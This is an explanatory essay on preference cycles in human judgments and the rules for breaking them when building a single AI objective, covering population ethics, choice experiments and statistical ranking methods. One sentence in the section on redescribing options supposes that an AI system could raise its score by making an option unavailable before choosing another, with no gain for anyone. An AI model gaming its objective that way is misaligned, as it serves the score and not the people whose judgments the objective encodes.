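# Breaking preference cycles when human judgments are turned into one AI objective

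## Preference cycles and why a single score cannot hold them

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise judgments that leads back to its start, as when a person judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Philosophers and economists have long argued about such cycles, mostly over whether a rational person may have them. Cycles also matter in practice to anyone who builds an AI system from human judgments, because the usual method gives every outcome one number and has the system pursue higher numbers. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so a single scale cannot match all three judgments. Whoever builds the scale has to overrule at least one of them and needs some way to decide which.

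Preference cycles can arise in ordinary choices. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives an example about renting, which Edward retells in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*. She is choosing among three apartments she can afford, and she cares about size, view and commute. The garden apartment has 40 square metres, a view of a garden and a five-minute commute. The lake apartment has 70 square metres and a view of a skyline, a lake and woods, but the commute takes an hour. The brick-wall apartment has 100 square metres, faces the building next door and is half an hour from work. Thoma prefers the lake apartment to the garden one (bigger, lovelier view), the brick-wall apartment to the lake one (bigger still, shorter commute) and the garden apartment to the brick-wall one (better view, shortest commute). Each preference is sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle.

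A pairwise judgment can be a strict preference, where one option is judged better, or indifference, where the two are judged equal. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, some rules are part of what these words mean. For example, someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee does not also prefer coffee to tea, and is not indifferent between them. Transitivity adds the requirement that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. Thoma's verdicts obey the basic rules but violate transitivity.

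A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. A reward function is its counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Either can serve as an AI system's objective, the single function its builders have it maximize. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this as the dominant approach to making AI systems act on human values, and trace it to rational choice theory in economics. Part of its appeal comes from representation theorems, which prove that any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms has a matching utility function. Transitivity is one of those axioms, and cyclic preferences violate it, so the theorems don't guarantee a utility function for a person who has them.

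### The sum around a loop

The obstacle takes two lines to prove. Write u(X) for the score of option X. Then, for any three options,

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0,

since every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A strict cycle would need all three brackets to be positive, and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero.

The same cancellation happens in a loop of any length. The proof does not depend on how the scores are computed, so a larger neural network or a better dataset makes no difference as long as each option has a single fixed score.

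Real judgments are rarely all-or-nothing. Ask a hundred people to compare two options, or ask one person on a hundred occasions, and the answers split. Log-odds measure the strength of such a split: they are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the share of answers that go one way. An even split has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two options flips the sign. The measure suits scores because of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. In that model the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. For a choice between A and B, with the scores in suitable units, p is e^u(A) divided by e^u(A) + e^u(B), and a line of algebra gives

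log(p/(1−p)) = u(A) − u(B).

If the model is right, log-odds are score differences, so they too must sum to zero around every loop. The sum therefore measures how inconsistent the preferences are, not only whether they form a cycle. The further it is from zero, the worse any set of scores will fit.

### The mere addition case

The apartments matter only to the tenant. A weightier cycle comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different numbers of people. Derek Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, restates a puzzle he first published in 1982, the Mere Addition Paradox. World A has a large population, all with a very high quality of life. World A+ has the same people, just as well off, plus an equally large extra group whose lives are modest but well worth living. World B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level between the two groups.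 To have something to calculate with, put everyone in A at 100, the extra group in A+ at 50, and everyone in B at 80. (Parfit gives no such figures.)

People judge each pair on different grounds. A+ differs from A only by the extra group, who have good lives and take nothing from the original people, so it is hard to see how adding them could make things worse. B and A+ have the same number of people, so the comparison depends on how well off they are, and B has a higher average (80 against 75) and no inequality. Between A and B, people focus on quality of life. Everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A, and most people do not think that doubling the population makes up for it.

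Fixed measures of a population avoid this cycle, but each contradicts one of the judgments behind it. Total wellbeing ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, contrary to the preference for A over B. Average wellbeing ranks A first, B second and A+ last, contrary to the case for adding the extra people.

Parfit claims only that A+, the outcome with the extra people, is *not worse* than A, which is weaker than preferring A+. This still leads to a contradiction. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity makes A better than A+, which he denies. In *Theory mere_addition_opt*, a version of the paradox for the proof assistant Isabelle, an automated prover also finds the claims inconsistent once betterness is transitive. The running example below uses the strict form, in which A+ is better than A. This form gives a full cycle and simpler arithmetic, but it assumes more than Parfit did.

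### Temkin's explanation

Larry Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2014) gives the fullest explanation of why sensible people would make all three judgments. It contrasts two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome can then, at least in principle, be assigned a single number, and "better than" is transitive because "higher number than" is. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on the alternative it is compared with. The same outcome may then have different values in different comparisons, so "better than" need not be transitive.

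The inequality in A+, for example, counts against it in a comparison with B, because the worse-off group could have been better off. It doesn't count against A+ in a comparison with A, because the alternative for that group is never to have existed. Dancy (2005), who quotes Temkin on this point in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, warns against confusing this claim with a similar one, that the inequality is harmless because it arose by adding people and taking nothing from anyone. An outcome's history is the same whatever the outcome is compared with, so including that history in the description of A+ still gives A+ one fixed value. Transitivity then holds, and the three judgments still contradict each other. They can be consistent only if the value of A+ depends on the alternative.

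Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, points out another way to get a cycle besides Temkin's. The values of the options can stay fixed, provided they have several dimensions and something other than addition combines them. Thoma's apartments fit this description well. Their size, view and commute never change from one comparison to the next, but each apartment beats one rival on two of the three counts and loses to the other on two. Muñoz concedes that "whichever wins on most counts" is a poor general rule, since an option could win narrowly on two counts and lose disastrously on the third. He offers better rules for the moral cases, and suspects that explaining those cases may not require shifting values.

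Whether Temkin or Muñoz is right matters less than one might expect to someone who has to write down an objective. Muñoz proves that transitivity follows when an option's value is a single number and is the same in every comparison. Temkin explains cycles by dropping the second condition, and Muñoz by dropping the first. An ordinary utility or reward function meets both conditions, so it cannot represent a cycle under either explanation.

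Neither account shows that the cycle is correct. Temkin used to argue that "better than" is not transitive. He now takes the more cautious view that his cases, some of which are built from long chains of small steps, are impossibility arguments: several attractive principles, including transitivity, cannot all be true, and people disagree deeply about which to reject. Rejecting transitivity does not avoid the main impossibility results in population ethics, since the handbook chapter *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* contains proofs of them that do not rely on it.

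### The running example

Suppose, then, that people compare the three worlds in pairs and answer as follows. The percentages are fictional.

| Judgment | Main reason | How often people make it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ better than A | Extra good lives, at no cost to anyone | 60% | 0.41 |
| B better than A+ | Higher average, no inequality | 85% | 1.73 |
| A better than B | Much higher quality of life | 70% | 0.85 |

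The log-odds around the loop add up to 2.99, but scores would require them to add up to zero. Scores that match the top two rows exactly must put B 2.14 above A, which predicts that people will prefer B to A about 89% of the time. In the example, they prefer A 70% of the time. Matching either of the other two pairs of rows also reverses the remaining judgment by a wide margin.

Pooling the judgments of different people can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes form a cycle although no single voter's preferences do. Muñoz illustrates it with three friends choosing a snack for the group, who rank apples, bananas and cherries in three different orders. Apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples, each by two votes to one. But pooling cannot account for all of the running example. Anyone with a consistent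 ranking of the three worlds agrees with at most two of the three judgments in the table, so if everyone were consistent, the percentages could total no more than 200, but they total 215. If each person gives steady answers, at least 15 in every 100 must agree with all three judgments, which makes their own preferences cyclic.

### Why anyone wants a single objective

The best-known argument against leaving a preference cycle in place is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, a stamp collector has cyclic preferences over three stamps. Say she prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She starts with the red stamp. A dealer trades her the green stamp for the red one and ten cents, then the blue for the green and ten cents, then the red for the blue and ten cents. She now has her original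 stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) extends this reasoning to every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

The money pump works only if the options can be held together with money and if, however much a person has already paid, there is always some fee small enough that she will pay it for the next swap. Stamps meet these conditions more easily than populations do, since people don't trade populations. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give a sequence of offers that exploits even an agent who reasons backwards from the end. This answers the objection that a collector with any foresight would see the dealer's plan and decline the first offer.

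A plainer motive is that training needs a definite target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then adjust the AI system so that its outputs score higher. That procedure has to know which outputs count as higher. A cycle gives no top to aim for: offered A, A+ and B together, a person with the cyclic judgments finds that whichever she picks, she judges another one better. The same trouble afflicts moral theories that tell people to bring about the best available outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* entry points out, such a theory combined with a cycle implies that no choice in the mere addition case is right. (Some people also value utility functions for their stability.)

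Even if all of this is sound, it supports having some ranking without showing which one. Three options have six strict rankings, and any of them would stop the stamp dealer and give a training run a consistent objective to optimize. Three of the six keep two of the judgments in the table and reverse one. The other three reverse two, which is more than necessary, but they are just as safe from exploitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that expected utility theory covers how a person's preferences should fit together, but not which preferences the person ought to have. Choosing among the three rankings that reverse only one judgment therefore requires some other basis, and Parfit's own position shows how awkward that choice is. He thinks A over B is the easiest of his claims to deny, so the argument seems to require rejecting it, but he is also strongly drawn to it and hopes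 someone will find a defence.

### Reversing a judgment and flattening it

A *dropped comparison* is a human judgment that the finished objective either reverses or turns into a tie. If the objective scores B above A, a system choosing between them will bring about B, the world that 70% of answers rejected. If it scores them equally, any slight extra consideration, such as cost or convenience, will decide the choice. An objective can also keep the direction of a judgment but get its strength wrong, for instance by predicting 55% where people gave 85%, which is a distortion but not a dropped comparison.

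Flattening one contested pair into a tie cannot preserve the other two judgments. If A and B get the same score, A+ would have to score both above A and below B, which is impossible. The three score differences around the cycle must sum to zero, so either at least one is negative, which reverses a judgment, or all three are zero. A designer who refuses to reverse any judgment in the running example therefore has to score A, A+ and B as equally good, and loses the 85% judgment along with the 60% one.

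## Deciding whether a cycle is an error or a considered judgment

Any set of scores for A, A+ and B contradicts at least one of the comparisons, but that comparison may not have been worth keeping. Someone may have misread a question, or the comparisons may come from several sensible people who disagree. The questions may have omitted a detail that changes the answer, or a person may hold all three judgments for good reasons. Each explanation needs a different test, and how much is lost by dropping a comparison depends on which explanation is right.

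| Source of the cycle | Test | What dropping a comparison does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one person's answers | Repeat the questions | Corrects a slip, provided the designer picks the right answer to drop |
| Pooling of people who are each consistent | Look at individuals | Overrules some people in favour of others |
| Options described too coarsely | Add the missing detail and ask again | Discards a judgment that a fuller description would keep |
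| Reasons that differ from pair to pair | Show the person all three judgments and ask whether they stand by them | Overrules a judgment the person still holds |

### Repeating the questions

Suppose someone has a settled ranking of three options but answers each question wrongly with probability e, independently each time. The answers to the three questions can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles. One takes a single slip, on the pair made up of the top and bottom options. The other takes two slips, one on each of the neighbouring pairs. The chance of a cycle is therefore

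e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A person with consistent preferences who slips on 10% of questions shows a cycle in 9% of triples of options, and someone who answers by tossing a coin shows one in 25%. Asking each question five times and keeping the majority answer reduces the 9% to less than 1%, so a cycle that remains is probably not a slip.

Moral judgments are unstable enough for this to matter. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these were repeated twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent on the two comparisons where seven of the eight listed features favoured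 the same patient. The study did not count cycles, but by the formula, deviations of this size would produce cycles in roughly 6% to 16% of triples if people were otherwise consistent and deviated at random.

The changes were not purely random. People's answers were less stable when they found a comparison difficult, weighed more features or took longer to decide. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that their views were settling. The largest group, 153 people, gave unstable answers and also kept changing how much weight they put on each feature. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which changes an AI system ought to respect. If a person changes her mind between Monday and Friday, her combined answers can form a cycle even if her preferences were never cyclic on either day. The remedy then is to ask all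 three questions again on the same day, since deleting the rarest answer might remove her new opinion. Repeating a question after a few minutes mostly catches slips, but waiting days also catches changes of mind.

Learning methods that tolerate noise make it hard to tell whether a cycle is an error or a considered judgment. A small neural network trained on pairwise choices can recover the correct order of a list even when 10% of the choices are random. If the choices contain a loop, the network still finds a reasonable order but gives the looped items similar scores. That makes sense for items people keep confusing, since they are probably about equally good, but it is misleading for a cycle of firm preferences. In the running example, 85% of answers prefer B to A+, which is too consistent to put down to confusion.

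### Looking at individuals

Pooled answers can form a cycle even without noise. This can happen when three evaluators rank the worlds of the running example by different standards. The first uses total wellbeing and the second uses average wellbeing. The third welcomes extra good lives but rejects B because it makes the original people worse off.

| Evaluator | Ranking, best first | A+ over A? | B over A+? | A over B? |
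|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | B, A+, A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average wellbeing | A, B, A+ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protects the original people | A+, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |

Each judgment wins by two votes to one, which is Condorcet's paradox again. Repeating the questions would not help, because all three people would give the same answers. Dropping a comparison would not correct anyone's mistake either. A designer who reverses "A over B" sides with the believer in total wellbeing against the other two, and needs a reason why that is fair. Detecting the problem reliably requires the same people to judge all three pairs, because nobody can reconstruct the rankings if each evaluator sees only one pair.

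How often should this happen? Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied the question on the assumption that every evaluator has a strict ranking. With three responses, they found by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings give a majority cycle. With n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

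1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches certainty exponentially fast as n grows. The growth comes from comparing more responses, not from adding evaluators, and three evaluators are enough. The proof assumes that evaluators draw their rankings independently and that no response is overwhelmingly more popular than another.

This result concerns whether a cycle exists somewhere, and many such cycles may be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so the cycle doesn't affect which response comes first. They also prove that if there are no ties, any majority cycle implies a cycle of three, so an auditor can look for cycles in a dataset by checking only triples.

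Real preference datasets are of limited use for estimating how often human judgments cycle. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has four language-model responses to each prompt, with separate annotations for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. If an annotator rates each response separately for helpfulness, comparisons based on those ratings cannot form a cycle, even if the annotator's direct comparisons of the pairs would have. To get cycles, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) selects three responses and compares each pair on a different quality. This shows how changing criteria produce cycles, but not how often people make such judgments. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) includes a cyclic set of preferences built from human evaluation scores, but uses it as an illustration and does not estimate how often cycles occur.

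Other work measures intransitivity in language models and game results rather than in human judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 datasets with LLaMA3 language models as judges. A model's cycles also need careful diagnosis, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that they can arise when repeated samples mix several coherent orderings. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) estimate that more than 70% of triples of professional players of the video game StarCraft II violate transitivity. But their condition also requires win rates to rise steadily as opponents get weaker, so a triple can violate it without forming a cycle.

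A correct count of cycles can still mislead, because a single judgment can create many of them. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle of three numbers, while preferring 0 to 101 creates a hundred. In both cases, reversing that one judgment removes every cycle.

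### Adding the missing detail

Regenwetter and colleagues also describe a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim suspects that she is irrational, but she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place closer to her classroom, so on any given day her preferences form a simple ranking by distance.

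The arithmetic is the same as for the three evaluators, with Monday, Wednesday and Friday in place of three people. But here no judgment has to be dropped, because an objective that takes account of where the adviser is can keep all of hers. Dropping one would send her across campus for no reason. A cycle is therefore a reason to ask what the evaluator knew or assumed in each comparison that the written options left out.

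Mixing consistent rankings cannot explain every set of answers. A second adviser in the story picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, but the alumni center over the coffee shop only 70% of the time. No mix of rankings can do this. Each of the first two preferences fails at most 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold the alumni center must beat the coffee shop. In general, if P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, a mix of rankings requires

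P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, another form of the 200% ceiling from the first section. For up to five options, an investigator can check it for every triple to find out whether some mix of rankings could produce the choice probabilities. The running example violates the inequality, so neither pooling nor a hidden change of circumstances can account for all of its cycle. Errors can break the ceiling if one pair is much harder than the other two, but not if the error rates are equal on all three pairs.

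### Cycles within one person

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people whose own choices were systematically cyclic. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and how later researchers interpreted it. Tversky used five lotteries for cash prizes, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. He predicted that people would ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring lotteries and choose the bigger prize, but would choose the better chance when comparing lotteries far apart in the sequence. In a first session, 8 of 18 students showed this pattern. Those eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other choices mixed in, and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money at the end of each session.

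Tversky counted a student as preferring one lottery to another if the student chose it more than half the time, and tested whether these majority preferences were transitive. He found significant violations in five of the eight students. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected a mistake in his statistical test and found significant violations in only one. Ranyard and colleagues, using more accurate methods, found them in three.

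Regenwetter and colleagues object to Tversky's test itself, because Jim's adviser would fail it even though she is consistent at every moment. They instead tested the triangle inequality, which allows a person to move between rankings. By that standard, at most two of Tversky's eight students fit poorly. The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers from many participants. Twelve fell outside the range a mix of rankings allows, and only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They conclude that claims of intransitive preference lack good evidence. *Risky decision making* (2016) adds that several attempts to repeat Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern.

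The later replies restore support for part of Tversky's claim. Ranyard and colleagues compared models with and without cycles, and found that one allowing cycles had the most support for six of the eight students. For three of these six, the evidence also counted against explaining their choices as any mix of consistent rankings. Earlier analyses of four replications found strong evidence against such mixes for about a quarter of participants. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) grades rationality by degree rather than as pass or fail. Among Tversky's eight students and 18 people from a later replication, it finds that 9 of the 26 meet its highest standard.

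Together, the studies suggest that a minority of people have real cycles over these lotteries, and that many apparent cycles come from noise or pooling. Anyone who finds a cycle in training data should suspect those causes first. But lotteries are a poor guide to the mere addition case. Tversky designed his lotteries to tempt people into ignoring small differences, whereas people can give separate moral reasons for each judgment about A, A+ and B.

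### Asking whether people stand by all three judgments

A cycle can be systematic and still be a mistake. Tversky first explained his results by a shortcut in which people ignore the difference in the chance of winning if it is below some threshold, and compare only the prizes. Someone who does this at every step may not notice that the small differences add up, and might well want to correct the result. In his second explanation, people compare the lotteries one feature at a time and weigh every advantage against every disadvantage, but the way they weigh differences does not add up consistently across pairs. Ranyard and colleagues found that weighing better explained the choices of five of the six students with cyclic patterns, while the shortcut better explained those of the sixth. So most of these cycles probably did not come from overlooking information, although this doesn't show that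 the students would have defended them.

A researcher can check whether a cycle is an error by showing the person all three judgments side by side and asking whether she wants to change any. People sometimes revise inconsistent choices once they see them together, and the designer then knows which comparison to drop. Another person might understand the conflict and still keep all three judgments, giving the separate reason for each pair listed in the running example. A designer who drops one of her judgments can't call it noise and has to justify overruling her.

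If the researcher introduces the judgments as inconsistent, people may change one just to look sensible, and the one they change may be whichever came last. It is safer to ask for the reason behind each judgment before mentioning any conflict, and to check a week later whether a revision has lasted. Keswani and colleagues likewise want researchers to collect reasons as well as choices.

### Measuring the cyclic part

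An investigator with a large dataset cannot interview everyone, but can estimate how much of the data no ranking could explain. The standard model in reward learning, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the log-odds that one option is preferred to another as the difference between their scores. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) adds a *cyclic part*, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. When the data cover every pair, the log-odds split into these two parts in only one way.

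With three options, the cyclic part of each comparison is a third of the loop's sum. In the running example the sum is 2.99, so the cyclic part is about 1.00. Subtracting it from the log-odds of 0.41, 1.73 and 0.85 leaves about −0.59, 0.74 and −0.15, which add up to zero, as score differences around a loop must. Measured by the sum of squares, the cyclic part is about 76% of the total.

Small samples produce some cyclic part by chance, so the model starts with a statistical assumption that pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support a larger value. It then generates thousands of sets of log-odds that are plausible given the data. The fraction of these sets that allow a ranking is the model's probability that a ranking exists. In simulations with ten options and 20 comparisons per pair, the model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 92% of the time. A Bayesian version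 of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model was badly overconfident because it ignores cycles, and its intervals contained the true log-odds only 36% of the time.

Okahara and colleagues applied the model to 10,693 contests among ten canaries. It attributed 57% of the structure to a hierarchy and 43% to cycles, and the chance that a single ranking fitted all the birds was negligible. For nine guanacos (relatives of the llama) with 503 recorded contests, the model put the probability of a single ranking at 63%. A designer who got the second result would do better to collect more comparisons than to drop any.

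The canary data also show that a fact about a pair can help explain a cycle. Male canaries usually dominated females, but a female tended to dominate her own mate during the breeding season. In one cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated another male, and that male dominated her. Sex alone cannot explain this, because a fixed trait only raises or lowers a bird's overall score, but whether two birds are mates can. Sex and mating together accounted for 34% of the cyclic part. The same method could estimate how far a recorded reason, such as "these people could have been better off", accounts for a cycle in human judgments.

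The split does not show whether a cycle comes from one evaluator's preferences or from pooling several evaluators' judgments. The three evaluators who ranked A, A+ and B differently produce pooled log-odds of 0.69 for each comparison, and the split assigns all of this to the cyclic part, although none of them has cyclic preferences.

### Redescribing the options

Dividing an option in two can also remove a cycle without dropping anything. Here, A+ becomes "A+ when the alternative was A" and "A+ when the alternative was B". If the first scores 0.41, A scores 0, B scores −0.85 and the second scores −2.58, the scores reproduce all three log-odds exactly and the ranking is transitive.

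However, any preference cycle can be explained away by dividing its options more finely. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and staying home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning it down would be cowardly. Maurice can say that staying home after refusing the mountains is a different option from staying home when the alternative was Rome. Broome accepts that this difference may be real, but if people can divide options however they like, transitivity never rules anything out. He therefore counts two options as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

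A+ plausibly passes if Temkin is right that its inequality counts against it only in the comparison with B. "A+ chosen on a Tuesday" would fail. But someone has to decide which differences can justify a preference, and the comparisons don't supply that moral judgment. Another problem is that the two versions of A+ contain the same people living the same lives, yet their scores differ by 2.99, the entire sum around the loop. No one can check this figure by asking people to choose between the two versions, because no single choice can include both. An AI system with this objective could also raise its score by making B unavailable before choosing A+, without improving anyone's life.

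Dividing a different option also removes the cycle, but it can change which world comes first when all three are available. Suppose that an alternative that makes an option worse in a pair still makes it worse when a third option is present. Then dividing A+ puts A first, dividing B puts A+ first, and dividing A puts B first. So a designer who divides an option to avoid choosing which comparison to drop must still choose which option to divide.

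The wording of the new descriptions determines how much the system can learn from them. "A+ when a fairer distribution was possible" includes a reason that could apply in many other choices, so judgments about it can carry over, while "B when A+ was available" mentions only the rival. If the designer splits each option into a separate version for each rival, ten options become 90, and no two of the 45 comparisons share an option. Any set of answers would then be consistent, but a judgment about one pair would give the system no information about any other.

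## Rules for choosing which comparison to drop

Some cycles remain after every check because the person understands the conflict and stands by all of her judgments. Building a single objective still requires dropping at least one comparison from each of these cycles. A *repair rule* is a procedure that turns judgments containing cycles into a ranking or a set of scores. Statisticians, economists and voting theorists have proposed many such rules, which can give different results even with only three options. In the running example, several rules put A first, one puts B first, and another leaves the three worlds unranked.

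A rule has to deal with the whole loop, because adjusting the one pair that looks wrong can leave the loop in place. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the blogger niplav quotes an example from the researcher Katja Grace. An agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges and values oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so it is no more consistent than before.

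### Fewest reversals and weakest judgments

The simplest rule is to reverse as few judgments as possible. Draw each judgment as an arrow from the better option to the worse one. A *minimum feedback arc set* is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops. In the running example, removing any one arrow breaks the loop, so there are three possible rankings (best first): A, B, A+; B, A+, A; and A+, A, B. Each world comes first in one ranking and last in another. Since every ranking reverses exactly one judgment, the rule gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

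We can break this tie by dropping the weakest judgment, the preference for A+ over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, A+. If the scores match the other two judgments exactly, A scores 2.58 higher than A+. That gap predicts that 93% of people will prefer A to A+, but only 40% do in the example.

When cycles overlap, "drop the weakest" can mean dropping the weakest judgment in each cycle or dropping the set of judgments with the lowest total strength that breaks every cycle. Suppose people prefer W to X with strength 1.0, X to Y and X to Z with strength 0.7 each, and Y to W and Z to W with strength 2.0 each. They also prefer Y to Z. Dropping the weakest judgment in each cycle removes both 0.7 judgments, for a total of 1.4, and gives the ranking Y, Z, W, X. But every cycle includes the preference for W over X, so dropping that one judgment is enough and removes a total of only 1.0. The ranking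 is then X, Y, Z, W, with X first instead of last.

*Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) measures how consistently households shop by finding the lowest total cost of ignoring enough preferences that no cycle remains. The cost of ignoring a preference is the price difference between the bundle a household bought and the cheaper one it could have bought instead. Passing up a bundle of groceries that was $100 cheaper is stronger evidence of a preference than passing up one that was $1 cheaper. For 977 households in the Denver area over two years, the average cost was 0.16% of spending, compared with 0.45% for simulated households that chose at random within the same budgets. Pooling 30 real households as if they were one shopper raised the cost to about 12%, more than for a pool of random households, so most of the inconsistency in the pool came from differences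 between households.

Prices provide a natural way to weight shoppers' preferences, but moral judgments have no prices. Dean and Martin let the analyst supply any set of weights. With log-odds as the weights, their procedure also drops the preference for A+ over A. With different weights, it could drop either of the other two preferences in the cycle.

### Least squares

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, choose scores that come as close as possible to all the comparisons at once. Their method, known as HodgeRank, minimizes the sum of squared gaps between the measured strengths and the score differences. They list several ways to measure strength, including log-odds. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the solution is simple: add up an option's log-odds against each of the others and divide by the number of options. For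 the running example, using unrounded log-odds, this gives

B: (1.73 − 0.85)/3 = 0.30
A: (0.85 − 0.41)/3 = 0.15
A+: (0.41 − 1.73)/3 = −0.44.

The ranking is B, A, A+, which reverses two judgments, although reversing one would have been enough to break the cycle. It predicts that 36% of people will prefer A+ to A, when in fact 60% do, and that 46% will prefer A to B, when 70% do.

Reversing two judgments gives the better fit because squaring penalizes one large error much more than several moderate ones. Matching two judgments exactly leaves the whole loop sum of 2.99 as error on the third, or 8.9 when squared. Least squares spreads that sum evenly, so the error on each judgment is its cyclic part, about 1.00, and the squared errors total only about 3.0. Subtracting the cyclic part reverses the two weaker judgments but not the strongest. In general, when a single loop makes up all the data,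 a judgment keeps its direction only if it is stronger than the loop's average.

The result depends heavily on squaring the errors. Jiang and colleagues also discuss minimizing the sum of absolute errors, which is less sensitive to outliers. In the running example, the smallest possible total is 2.99, and all six rankings can achieve it, so this method doesn't determine which to choose. If every judgment counts as 1 regardless of its strength, the squared version scores all three worlds equally.

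In HodgeRank, Jiang and colleagues treat the leftover error as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They say that if it is large, no reasonable overall ranking exists, and they stress that the cycles responsible need not be mistakes. In the running example, the leftover error is the cyclic part, 76% of the total, so by their standard nobody should rely on the ranking B, A, A+. This warning is lost in an objective built from the three scores, because the scores preserve the ranking but not the size of the error.

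Aird and Shovelain (2020), whose work niplav summarizes, apply a similar idea to options that vary continuously. They picture states of the world as points on a map, with wealth along one axis and security along the other. At each point, an arrow shows which small change a person would like. If her preferences are consistent, the map has hills and valleys, and every arrow points uphill. Inconsistent preferences can have curl, so she can follow the arrows around a circle and end up where she began. Helmholtz decomposition, a technique from physics, splits the arrows into a part that comes from a landscape of scores and a part that circulates. The arrows record only small changes, so if a person also has a view about two distant states, the map can represent it only as the sum of the steps between them.

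### The transitive core

A more cautious approach ranks two options only when the rest of the judgments support it. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, writes x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y" and keeps this judgment only if, for every option z,

z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

In words, anything at least as good as x must be at least as good as y, and x must be at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as. In the running example, take the judgment that A+ is better than A, and let z be B. B is better than A+, so the first condition requires B to be at least as good as A, but people prefer A to B. The other two judgments fail in the same way, so the transitive core leaves all three worlds unranked, rather than ranking them as equally good.

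The core works well when small errors of perception cause the inconsistency. Someone may not taste the difference between two cups of tea with nearly the same amount of sugar. She may then call each cup in a long row equal to the next, although she can easily tell the first from the last. Nishimura proves that the core can recover her exact order of preference. Two cups that taste the same to her may still compare differently with a third, and the core ranks them by that difference. The proof requires that the options vary continuously and that their values span more than twice the smallest difference she notices.

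Nishimura also applies the core to groups whose members want the same things but disagree about probabilities. If the group counts one option as at least as good as another whenever any member thinks so, the resulting comparisons can form cycles. The core keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. This suggests that AI training could use the core to find the comparisons that no other judgment contradicts. But a designer who needs a number for every option must use another rule for the rest.

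### Rules from welfare economics

Economists face a similar problem when they judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that the resulting relation has no cycles if the data include choices from every finite set of options, not only from pairs.

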